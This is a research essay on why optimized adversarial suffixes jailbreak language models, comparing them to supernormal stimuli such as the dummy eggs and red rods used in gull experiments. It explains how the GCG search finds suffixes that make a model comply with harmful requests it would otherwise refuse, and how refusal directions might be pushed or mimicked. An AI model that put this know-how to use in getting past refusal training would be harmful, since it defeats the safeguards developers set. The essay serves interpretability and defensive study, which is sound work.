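# Optimized adversarial suffixes as supernormal stimuli for language model features

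## Two explanations of why nonsense suffixes work

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved or was learned. The textbook case is a bird that prefers a large, gaudy dummy egg to its own. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker finds with a search program and appends to a request so that a language model answers what it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, a system that mostly works well responds wrongly to an artificial input, and the mechanism may be the same. The suffix may push some quantity inside the model to values that never occurred in training, while the rest of the model responds to that quantity as usual. The main rival explanation is that the suffix contains patterns that the model learned because they predict something in its training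 data, and that these patterns are easy to forge.

### Tokens, features and refusal

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position using the lists at earlier positions. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It generates text by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the end of the sequence and repeating the process.

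The number that a single neuron takes on a given input is its activation. Researchers use the same word for directions. If *h* is the list of numbers at one position in one layer, treated as a vector, and *v* is a vector of length one, then the activation along *v* is the dot product *a* = *v* · *h*. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French", and the usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction, with a larger *a* where the property is more strongly present. (In research on image classifiers the word is looser and covers any function of the input that helps to predict the label.)

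A feature's natural range is the span of values it takes on ordinary text like the model's training data. The range has no sharp edge, so measuring it requires choosing a sample of text and a cut-off, such as the bounds that contain 99.9% of the feature's values on that sample. A different sample can give a different range.

A model trained only to predict the next token does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Developers add that behaviour afterwards by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals. A simple way to find the effect of this training in the model's activations is to average them over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference is the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations induces refusal, and removing it suppresses refusal.

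Suffixes get around this training without changing the model. Most of those studied here come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG starts with a filler string and scores it by how likely the string makes a compliant opening to the model's answer. It then uses gradients to estimate how each possible token swap would change the score, shortlists the most promising swaps, keeps the best one it tries, and repeats. Some of the resulting strings work on only one request, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that others generalize to many requests not used in the search.

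GCG optimizes the suffix only for its effect on the output. Any change in the model's features is a by-product, which is why the mechanism is open to dispute.

### The supernormal reading and its rivals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmless requests have values between −3 and 1 along the refusal direction, and harmful requests have values between 4 and 8. The natural range over all requests is then −3 to 8. The model refuses an attacker's harmful request, which has a value of 6, but complies after the attacker adds a suffix.

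On the supernormal explanation, the suffix pushes the value to around −9, lower than any ordinary request does. The later layers have learned to treat low values as evidence that a request is safe, and a value of −9 outweighs everything in the prompt that points to harm. The exaggerated feature could also be a different one, such as a feature for "the answer begins here", pushed above its usual maximum. In either case, the model's response depends on the feature going beyond its ordinary range.

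The non-robust-feature reading attributes the suffixes' effect to patterns in the training data. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the right answer on natural data but that a small deliberate change to the input can reverse. The idea comes from work on image classifiers. For text, it would mean, for instance, that certain formatting or rare words tend to precede helpful answers in the data, so a model that relies on them predicts well. A search program could then add these cues after a request where they do not belong. People see nonsense because they do not use those cues. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) comes close to this view. When models read scrambled text, the tokens decoded from their intermediate layers included some of the keywords in their natural order, so the text held usable information despite its appearance. The paper also notes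 that the early studies of jailbreak prompts did not address whether those prompts reflect features of natural language.

A third possibility is mimicry, in which an input deceives the model because its feature values fall within the normal range for something else, without any exaggeration. Here the suffix lowers the harmful request's feature value from 6 to 0, where harmless requests ordinarily lie, and the model treats it as harmless. Similarly, a forged banknote passes because it resembles a real one, and making it more colourful than the real one would not help.

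The three readings lead to different expectations about what an experimenter should find.

| | Supernormal stimulus | Non-robust feature | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the feature value land? | Outside its natural range | Inside it; no need to leave | Inside it, in the part normal for something else |
| Does the response grow with the size of the push? | Yes, past the edge of the range, at least for a stretch | Yes, as the pattern gets clearer, but within the range | Until the copy passes; little after that |
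| Would holding the feature within its natural range stop the effect? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the pattern useful on ordinary data? | The feature is; its exaggerated value does not occur there | Yes, by definition | Not necessarily |

The test in the third row is an intervention on the running model. The experimenter computes *a*, finds the nearest value *a′* inside the natural range, and replaces *h* with *h* + (*a′* − *a*)*v*. This changes the one feature and leaves every direction orthogonal to *v* unchanged. In the example, it would move −9 up to −3. If the model now refuses, the suffix needed the out-of-range value to work, and the supernormal explanation holds for this feature. If the model still complies, −3 was enough, and the suffix did not need to push the feature out of range. Measuring an out-of-range value is therefore not enough to decide between the two explanations.

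"Natural range" here must mean the feature's range over all ordinary requests. Holding the feature between 4 and 8, its range for harmful requests, might well stop a mimic too, but that would amount to marking the request as harmful by hand.

The second row is a weaker test than it looks, because a supernormal stimulus can fail by being too extreme. When animals learn to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, their response can peak somewhat beyond the rewarded stimulus and then fall, which biologists call peak shift, or it can keep rising in an open-ended gradient. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a 2019 review of how mate preferences evolve, describes both patterns. An experimenter who tests only very large pushes could therefore miss the effect.

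Growth in a response is not by itself evidence of exaggeration either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the vulnerability of image classifiers to their linear nature. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its *n* inputs. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum rises by ε*nm*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so a shift of 0.01 in each raises the sum by about 1,500 times the average weight. The response grows in proportion to ε, even though almost every pixel can stay within its ordinary range. The linearity argument does not establish whether the sum also stays within its ordinary range.

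Text can't be adjusted gradually the way a photograph's contrast can, because a token is either in the string or not. An experimenter therefore has to measure the size of the push inside the model, or add a multiple of *v* directly to the activations and watch how the behaviour changes as the multiple rises.

An input can be unlike natural data without taking any single feature outside its natural range. A man 1.95 metres tall is unremarkable, and so is one who weighs 50 kilograms, but a man who is both is very unusual. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, mentions as one explanation of adversarial examples that they push inputs off the manifold of natural inputs, the thin region of all possible inputs where real ones lie. That can happen without any feature becoming extreme. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025)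 found that machine-generated prompts consist mostly of punctuation and nouns that are rarer in the training data, and that small subsets of the model's activations clearly distinguish them from natural text. This is evidence against a mimicry so complete that the model's internal state looks ordinary throughout. But a suffix could still be within the harmless range on the one feature that controls refusal while looking odd on many others, and the result does not show that any of the distinguishing activations has an extreme value.

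### How more than one reading can be true

The two explanations conflict only when they are about the same variable. A model computes many quantities in sequence, and a suffix that pushes one of them to an extreme value may leave the next at a normal value.

Suppose that a certain type of token weakly but genuinely predicts a helpful answer, and that each such token adds 0.5 to some feature in a later layer. Ordinary prompts contain at most six of these tokens, so the feature never rises above 3. A suffix made of twenty raises it to 10. At the level of the tokens, the non-robust-feature explanation is right, because each token is a valid cue and the model uses it as one. In the later layer, the supernormal explanation may be right, because ordinary prompts never produce a value of 10. If this feature also lowers the value along the refusal direction from 6 to 0, an experimenter who looks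 only at that direction will report mimicry. All three descriptions of the suffix would be correct because they refer to different variables, so a claim that suffixes are supernormal stimuli is incomplete unless it specifies the variable.

Mimicry and non-robust features can both explain the same variable, because mimicry concerns what value the variable takes, while the non-robust features explanation concerns why the model relies on the pattern that produced that value. Only the last row of the table distinguishes them, and filling it in requires checking whether the pattern predicts anything in ordinary data.

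Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field has no consensus on the fundamental mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose that superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, may be a major cause or even the primary one. If two features have overlapping directions, raising one also raises the other a little, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects. In small toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only whether training for robustness changed superposition, and found that it did. Superposition would explain how a string with no visible connection to a feature can change that feature's value. The small effects could add up to −9 or to 0, so this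 account is compatible with both an exaggerated value and a mimicked one.

### Who has made the comparison

The link between supernormal stimuli and artificial neural networks is older than language models. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) argued that any mechanism for recognizing signals inevitably responds with some bias, and that such biases may be enough to explain extravagant ornaments in male animals. They trained small networks to recognize males of the right species, and the networks responded more to exaggerated versions of the training images than to the images themselves.

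In a follow-up model from 1994, Enquist and Arak let coloured patterns and a small network evolve together. Symmetrical patterns emerged, apparently because recognition systems favour symmetry. Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and also got symmetry, but noticed that it presented each pattern in only four orientations, 90 degrees apart. When they used sixteen orientations, the winning patterns became much more uniform in colour, and the apparent preference for complex symmetry turned out to be a preference for homogeneity. The look of the optimized patterns had suggested the wrong feature even though the network had only fifteen hidden neurons, and a gibberish suffix is a far worse guide to the features of a model with billions of parameters.

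*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) draws the parallel most explicitly for modern networks. It discusses feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to maximize the activation of a chosen neuron. Evans calls the resulting images superstimuli, meaning that they cause higher activation than the training images do. He likens them to the superstimuli known from research on animal behaviour because they are simplified, unlike the training data, and intensely activating. He also cites abstract images by the artist Tom White that act as superstimuli for a pornography filter, which is close to a safety mechanism.

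Neuroscience has similar cases. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) describes stimuli, designed with the help of artificial networks, that make living neurons fire faster than natural stimuli do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, the predicted response to the optimized image was about four times as large as the response to a photograph of a face. The paper calls such an image a "super-stimulus", but it compared the image with only one portrait and one line drawing, which are too few to establish the range of responses to natural faces.

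The closest example for language models is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which optimized text and images to maximize a model's expressed preferences. In contrived choices, models preferred the optimized text to saving a human life. The images look like noise to people, but the text is a readable list of pleasant things such as sunlight, fresh bread and good friends. The Center calls these inputs "AI drugs". *AI Wellbeing* measured what models chose and reported, so it leaves open whether any internal feature went beyond its natural range.

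A literature search found no work that develops the comparison between adversarial suffixes and supernormal stimuli. The comparison also does not automatically carry over from images. Feature visualization maximizes an activation, so a successful search will almost certainly produce an activation higher than any in the training data. GCG maximizes the probability of a compliant answer, and it can succeed without pushing any feature's activation beyond its range in the training data.

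## Dummy eggs and painted beaks

The biologists who discovered supernormal stimuli made their dummies by hand, so they knew which property they had enlarged and could measure by how much. Researchers studying an adversarial suffix have to look inside the model for the enlarged property, if there is one. The bird experiments show what good evidence of exaggeration looks like and how such evidence can mislead.

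### Eggs that gulls prefer to their own

Herring gulls nest on the ground and roll back eggs that lie outside the nest. Tinbergen (1948) reported in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds try to incubate rounded objects of widely varying size and colour. He argued that an innate response depends on only a few properties of an object, which he called sign stimuli. In experiments that he and Booy published in 1937, blue, yellow, black and white eggs were equally effective, but the gulls threw every red object out of the nest. Offered a normally shaped wooden egg painted intense red, a gull would start to sit down, break off to peck at the egg, and start again. Tinbergen concluded that the egg's shape released sitting and its colour released pecking.

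Choice tests provided evidence that birds may prefer an odd object rather than merely accept it. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described a test that offered oystercatchers a normal-sized egg, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long as the gull's. The birds usually chose the largest. Koehler and Zagarus had reported in 1937 that ringed plovers, whose own eggs are light brown with darker spots, preferred white eggs with black spots.

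Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, extended the gull work. According to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté* (1999), his group in Groningen spent twelve breeding seasons on it between 1951 and 1974 and tested the birds with pairs of dummy eggs. The group used about two hundred dummies, including glass, square and giant ones, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*.

Delius (1984) summarizes the results in a review of the group's monograph, *The Herring Gull and its Egg, Part II*. The chance that a gull retrieved a dummy rose with size, from half to twice the normal length. A weaker tendency favoured the normal size, and the group attributed it to fear of the large dummies. Gulls preferred green backgrounds, then brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown was close to the commonest colour of real eggs. Lighter backgrounds helped, as did speckles that were darker,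 smaller and more numerous. (The University of Groningen tells visitors to its museum that gulls care little about dots or colour, but the monograph's detailed tests are the better guide.)

Each property contributed to the dummy's appeal independently, so the group could combine favourable values. A green dummy, 50% larger than a normal egg and densely covered in dark speckles, was clearly more effective than real eggs. Delius thought that the test protocols seemed quite arbitrary, and that the monograph did not adequately explain why the standard dummies, which were meant to copy natural eggs, worked less well than the real ones. The experimenters had presumably failed to copy something that mattered to the gulls.

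Tinbergen called this adding up of different cues heterogeneous summation. One of his examples is the grayling, a butterfly whose males pursue passing females. A white paper model that glided past attracted few males, but painting it dark improved it as much as making it flutter did. An object can therefore produce an abnormally strong response without being extreme in every property, or perhaps in any.

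### Chicks and the red rod

A hungry herring gull chick pecks at its parent's beak, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip, and the parent regurgitates food. Goethe tested the patch in 1937 with two stuffed heads, one with the patch painted over in yellow. Tinbergen reports that two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other.

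Tinbergen then made cardboard heads with patches of various colours. Textbooks often cite this experiment as proof that chicks prefer red, but ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, point out that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed his design, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other. He later adjusted the figures, and came to describe an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often.

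Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of Tinbergen's models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it was not the chicks' favourite, and their interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he had no experiment to support it. The original data sheets survived in Leiden, and Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, describes how ten Cate compared them with the published accounts. In a separate essay, ten Cate showed that each of Tinbergen's successive accounts differed more from the data.

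This correction concerns the colour of the patch. The evidence for exaggeration comes from a later paper by Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950), who modified model heads in many ways. They found that the most effective object was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, and it hardly resembled a head. They did not test the difference statistically.

In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) did so with a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. The first test compared an ordinary model head, the rod, and four heads that each had one of the rod's features.

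| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The rod drew twice as many pecks as the ordinary head. The increases from the four separate features add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.50, so heterogeneous summation accounts for the preference. Most of the effect came from the stripes, which adult gulls do not have.

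The result differed in a second test, in which each altered model lacked one of the rod's features. The rod drew 21.95 pecks and the ordinary head 20.09, which is not a reliable difference. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing many highly attractive models in one session had made the chicks peck more at all of them. The size of a supernormal effect can therefore depend on what else the experimenter shows.

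The chicks also responded best to rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres across, and less to thinner rods of 1 millimetre or thicker rods of 10 millimetres.

The chicks' preference for the rod is well established, but it is still unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees the red patch from below, where it looks elongated. Ross-Smith found that chicks pecked no more at a model seen from below than at an ordinary one, and noted that chicks of gull species without a red patch also prefer the rod. The rod may instead look like food, since worms are thin, reddish and ringed. Conover and Miller had observed in 1981 that chicks call when they see a model head but are nearly silent in front of a rod, even while pecking at it vigorously. In Ross-Smith's feeding tests, almost sixty years after the discovery, the chicks chose food that shared features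 with the rod, but these tests could not rule out that the preference is an accidental by-product of the chicks' nervous system.

Whether a stimulus counts as supernormal depends on the sample used to define the natural range. Adult Arctic terns have a plain red beak in the breeding season and a black-tipped one in winter. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) reports that chicks pecked more at a red model with a black tip than at a plain red one. The black-tipped beak is outside the range that chicks normally see, but within the range for the species.

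### Why exaggeration works

Selection can shape a response only to stimuli that animals meet. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that supernormal preferences arise when selection acts on one side only. If objects smaller than an egg are usually pebbles or eggs that will not hatch, gulls that ignore them leave more offspring. But no gull can lay an egg twice the normal size, so gulls never meet one and selection does not act against preferring it. A response that increases with size across the natural range works well, and selection has not prevented it from increasing beyond that range.

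Learning can produce the same result within one animal's lifetime. In an experiment by Hanson (1959), pigeons got food for pecking at a green light of 550 nanometres but not for pecking at a slightly yellower one. They later pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which is further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded light was. This effect is called peak shift, and Derenne and colleagues list Staddon among those who have used it to explain supernormal preferences.

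The standard explanation goes back to Spence (1937), whose theory Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe. Reward creates a tendency to respond, called excitation, which spreads to similar stimuli. Lack of reward creates inhibition, which spreads in the same way, and the animal's response reflects the difference between the two. Let *x* be the stimulus's position on some scale, with the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. Let inhibition be half as strong as excitation and equally wide. The net response is then

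*R*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − ½ exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2).

At *x* = 0, the rewarded stimulus, excitation is 1 and inhibition is about 0.30, leaving a net response of 0.70. A small step to the right barely reduces excitation, because its curve is flat at the top, but lowers inhibition by about 0.03 for every 0.1 of movement. The net response therefore rises at first, peaking at about 0.74 near *x* = 0.29, and then declines as excitation falls faster than inhibition. It is back to 0.70 by *x* = 0.6 and close to zero by *x* = 3.

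Moving the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to −2 would shrink the shift from 0.29 to about 0.11. This is consistent with Hanson's finding that the shift was larger when the two colours were harder to tell apart.

A linear readout multiplies *x* by a weight and adds a constant. It behaves very differently from the curve, even though the line *L*(*x*) = 0.70 + 0.59*x* gives the same responses at both training stimuli.

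| Stimulus *x* | Overlapping curves | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.47 |

Measurements at −1 or 0 could not show which rule an animal follows. Some exaggeration strengthens the response under both rules, but a large exaggeration produces no response under the first, while under the second the response keeps growing.

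Animals show both patterns. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed many experiments and found that responses often keep rising as a stimulus intensifies, but tend to follow a bell-shaped curve when the stimulus varies in something other than intensity. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, accordingly call peak shift a "directional, but limited" preference. People are often closer to the linear case. Livesey and McLaren note that in most experiments where people sort simple stimuli into categories, accuracy keeps rising up to the most extreme stimuli tested.

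Researchers have usually attributed supernormal stimuli to innate bias and peak shift to learning, but Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the two. One reason to distinguish them, cited by Ross-Smith, is that peak shift can only exaggerate an existing trait, while an innate bias can also favour a new one. Female least auklets, for example, prefer males with artificial crests, although males of their species have none. The distinction matters for gibberish suffixes, which might work by being strange as well as by exaggerating familiar features.

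The small networks in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* are an artificial example of one-sided shaping. According to India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, the strength of the output represented the female's response, and the training procedure imitated natural selection. This training scores a network only on the males it receives as input, so its response to a longer tail depends on whatever weights happened to handle the ordinary tails well.

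*An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* argues that such simple models may not behave like real animals' recognition systems, and that their response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift. The objection is serious because, as the table above shows, a network and an animal can respond the same way to every ordinary stimulus but in opposite ways to an extreme one.

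A language model has elements of both patterns. The activation along a direction is linear and has no upper limit. But most models rescale the whole list of numbers before each layer uses it, so as a feature grows very large, its rescaled value eventually stops increasing and the other features shrink relative to it. The response should therefore rise past the natural range and then level off or fall, but the point where this happens has to be measured.

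### A working mechanism in abnormal conditions

A gull that rolls a giant wooden egg into its nest wastes its effort, but biologists do not usually conclude that the gull is defective. The same brain serves it well in a colony where no one has placed dummy eggs.

Ruth Millikan's theory of biological function supports this verdict. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a mechanism's function is the effect that explains why natural selection preserved it. Its normal conditions are those in which it historically produced that effect, whether or not they are common today. The function of the gull's egg-rolling mechanism is to return eggs to the nest, and it evolved where large speckled ovals were eggs. That condition doesn't hold for a dummy, so the mechanism fails to perform its function even though it isn't malfunctioning.

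Fred Dretske's essay "Misrepresentation" (1986) gives a cleaner example. Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field, which leads them down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby leads them up into oxygen-rich water that kills them. The bacteria's magnets still align them with the surrounding field, but following that field no longer takes them away from oxygen.

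Philosophers disagree about whether the animal has made a mistake. Karen Neander, in "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995), discussed frogs that snap at any small dark moving thing, including pellets. She argued that the function of the frog's visual system is to detect small dark moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has detected one correctly. By the same reasoning, the gull's visual system correctly detects a large speckled oval, and the failure lies in the link between such ovals and eggs. On Millikan's view, the gull has mistaken wood for an egg, because what counts is what the gull needs the object to be.

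In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Robert Cummins defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. His account gives no fixed standard of normal conditions, because which conditions count as normal depends on the capacity one wants to explain.

Training can take the place of natural selection in this argument. If training rewarded a model for refusing harmful requests in ordinary wording, a suffix puts the refusal mechanism in conditions it never had to handle during training. Unlike a gull, a model also has designers, who want it to refuse attackers. By their standard, a successful suffix reveals a defect even if every part of the model does exactly what training shaped it to do.

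### The cuckoo's egg

Many cases of deception by resemblance also involve normal function in abnormal conditions, so that description alone cannot identify a supernormal stimulus. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, and many of its eggs look like the host's own. A host accepts such an egg because its colour, pattern and size are close enough to those of an ordinary egg, not because they are exaggerated.

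Dainson and colleagues (2017) note that hosts typically tell foreign eggs from their own by shape, colour, pattern or size. Where cuckoos are common, a host gains by rejecting eggs that are either too large or too small. Herring gulls face no such pressure, which Delius gives as the reason they don't recognise their own eggs precisely. Enlarging a gull's dummy egg beyond the normal size should therefore make it more attractive, up to a point, whereas enlarging a cuckoo's egg beyond the host's range should make a discriminating host more likely to throw it out.

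The cuckoo chick is harder to classify. Ross-Smith lists it as a natural supernormal stimulus because its large, colourful gape and intense begging calls stimulate the host more than the host's own chicks do, though at least one study disagrees. Other biologists have compared a single cuckoo chick's calls with those of a whole brood. The calls are exaggerated for one host chick but may be ordinary for a full nest, in which case the cuckoo is mimicking a brood.

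### What a suffix would have to show

The red rod shows why a claim of exaggeration has to name the exaggerated feature. After decades of work, biologists still could not say whether chicks were responding to an exaggerated beak or an exaggerated worm. For a suffix, the named feature should also affect refusal on ordinary requests. A feature that becomes active only when the suffix is present would be more like the auklets' crest. It could still explain the attack, but through novelty rather than exaggeration.

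The experimenter then has to show that the suffix takes the feature beyond its natural range, as measured on text similar to the text on which the model learned its response. The response must also exceed the natural one, as it did when gulls preferred the green dummy to real eggs. A suffix that makes a model treat a harmful request like an ordinary harmless one is a mimic, like the cuckoo's egg. The labels "refused" and "complied" are too coarse to distinguish a mimic from a supernormal stimulus, so the experimenter needs a graded measure, such as the probability of a compliant opening. The experimenter should also push the feature by several different amounts, because a response that follows the overlapping curves has almost vanished by *x* = 3.

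Deleting parts of the suffix helps show which ones matter, but a part can matter even if the suffix still works without it. Tinbergen warned of the same problem in animals: when several cues together far exceed the threshold for a response, the animal still responds after any one of them is removed. His solution was to weaken the other cues until the total was close to the threshold, then remove the cue of interest. For a suffix, this means testing tokens on requests that the model only just answers.

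Another explanation to rule out is that the suffix triggers or blocks a separate process. The red egg had a good shape but failed because its colour triggered an attack. Similarly, a suffix might succeed by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request, without exaggerating any feature.

The choice of comparisons matters as much here as it did for the chicks. A model that starts fresh with each prompt doesn't tire of a stimulus as ten Cate's chicks did, but studying only successful suffixes can still distort the results. A fair comparison would include failed strings from the same search, random strings of the same length, and the ordinary requests that activate the feature most strongly. If the failed strings push the feature's activation just as far outside its usual range, the extreme value is probably a side effect of gibberish.

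Biologists could shrink a dummy egg while keeping its colour and speckles, but they could not directly reduce the size the gull perceived. In a language model, the equivalent of reducing the perceived size is holding a feature within its natural range while the suffix stays in place.

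## Prompts searched to maximize one neuron

A suffix can be a supernormal stimulus for a feature only if some string of tokens activates that feature more strongly than ordinary text does. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searches for prompts that maximize a single number inside Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. That number is usually the activation of one neuron. The target is harmless, and the model has no refusal training for a prompt to bypass.

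The study is an early demonstration on an old model, Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that they had chosen it for historical reasons and would now consider smaller and more capable models.

Researchers had for years been synthesizing images that strongly activate an artificial neuron, but tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually. A 2018 attempt to do the same with text for BERT, an earlier language model, adjusted the lists of numbers that represent the tokens and then replaced each list with the nearest real token. The resulting text could activate the neuron only weakly.

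### How the search works

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into a method they call Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. It starts with eight random prompts, each twelve tokens long, and improves them in rounds.

At the start of a round, the program represents each position in a prompt as a list of about 50,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The number for the token in that position is 1, and the others are 0. The model can also process lists with fractional values, so the program can compute a gradient, which estimates how the score would change if any one number rose slightly. If *g*(*u*) is the gradient for the current token *u* and *g*(*v*) is the gradient for another token *v*, replacing *u* with *v* should change the score by about *g*(*v*) − *g*(*u*).

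This estimate extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete swap, so it is often wrong. The program uses it only to make a shortlist of the 512 most promising tokens for each position, which cuts about 600,000 possible single swaps to about 6,000. It then picks 32 of these at random for each of the eight current prompts, runs the model on all 256 altered prompts, and chooses eight for the next round. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the set, because the search often gets stuck where no single swap helps. A full search of 300 rounds tries about 77,000 prompts and takes around 200 seconds on one graphics card.

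A search for activation alone produces gibberish, since fluent text makes up a tiny part of all possible strings. The score therefore includes a penalty for unlikely text:

*L* = *f* − λ*H*

Here *f* is the neuron's activation and *H* is the prompt's average cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. (Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* to the power *H*.) In twelve-token stretches of the Pile, Pythia's training text, *H* averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues count prompts with *H* below 6 as reasonably ordinary. The number λ sets how heavily the score penalizes a high *H*. Each of the eight places in the set has its own λ, between 0.1 and 10, and goes to the prompt that scores best with that λ.

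For one neuron in layer 2, the search found a fairly readable prompt, ending in "other discoursing agencies. In Chap", with an activation of 2.59 and an *H* of 4.40. It also found a string of fragments, including "shinelicense Copyright Sent", with an activation of 6.71 and an *H* of 11.96. The fragments score higher at λ = 0.1 (5.51 versus 2.15), but the readable prompt scores higher at λ = 1 (−1.81 versus −5.25). Nonsense increases the activation of other neurons less. For one in layer 17, activation rose only from 3.03 to 3.62 when the perplexity of its best prompt rose from 94 to 7,854.

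GCG is the same search with a set of one prompt and λ = 0. An attacker replaces *f* with the likelihood of a compliant opening. GCG doesn't penalize unlikely text, so its suffixes would tend to look like nonsense whatever mechanism makes them work. Their appearance is therefore weak evidence for any of the explanations.

Thompson and colleagues also tried a target closer to an attack. They searched for prompts that make "dog" the model's most likely next token. They barred every token containing the word, because the search otherwise often just repeats it. A nearly readable prompt about "animaux" that can "quickly startle your" had a perplexity of 91 and made "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as the next candidate. One beginning "canine not running", with a perplexity of 208, made it about 26 times as likely. The strangest prompt, with a perplexity of 18,840, made it about 100 times as likely,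 but it also began with "canine", so the result doesn't separate the effect of this ordinary cue for dogs from the effect of the fragments around it.

### The "for example" neuron

Neuron 5 in layer 10 responds to phrases that introduce an example. Thompson and colleagues ran the search on it sixty times from different random starts, and the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single search that finds only weak activations is therefore poor evidence that a neuron cannot respond strongly. Likewise, a single failed search for an adversarial suffix is poor evidence that none exists.

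To find out how strongly natural text activates the neuron, they scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 stretches with the highest activations. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for ordinary text, the searched prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the natural ones. If the search could use stranger text, it went further still. These are some of the prompts it found:

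| Last words of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "(i.e" | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| "(eg" | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "(so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

Thompson and colleagues report that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate the neuron even more strongly than the familiar phrases do. They suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and that its activation rises when a prompt contains more than one. In ordinary text, each phrase is a good sign of an example, but writers don't normally use both in a row, just as no gull lays an egg that is green, oversized and densely speckled. The search combines the phrases, and their effects on the neuron add up, as the effects of a dummy egg's separate properties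 do in gulls.

However, stacking doesn't explain the highest activations in the table. Two prompts end in "so for example", with activations of 7.34 and 10.13. The second has the words "Longlowball in percent apart used number" and an opening bracket before the phrase, so the difference must come from those words or the bracket. The stacked phrase "(ie example, if" activates the neuron less than the plain "so for example". To measure the effect of stacking, an experimenter would have to keep the opening words fixed and change only the ending, as Ross-Smith did by adding one feature of the red rod at a time to a model gull's head.

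Thompson and colleagues had a suitable tool, which replaced each token of a prompt in turn with 32 shortlisted alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. For a neuron in layer 2, the tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also responded to earlier context. They published results from this tool for other neurons but not for the "for example" prompts.

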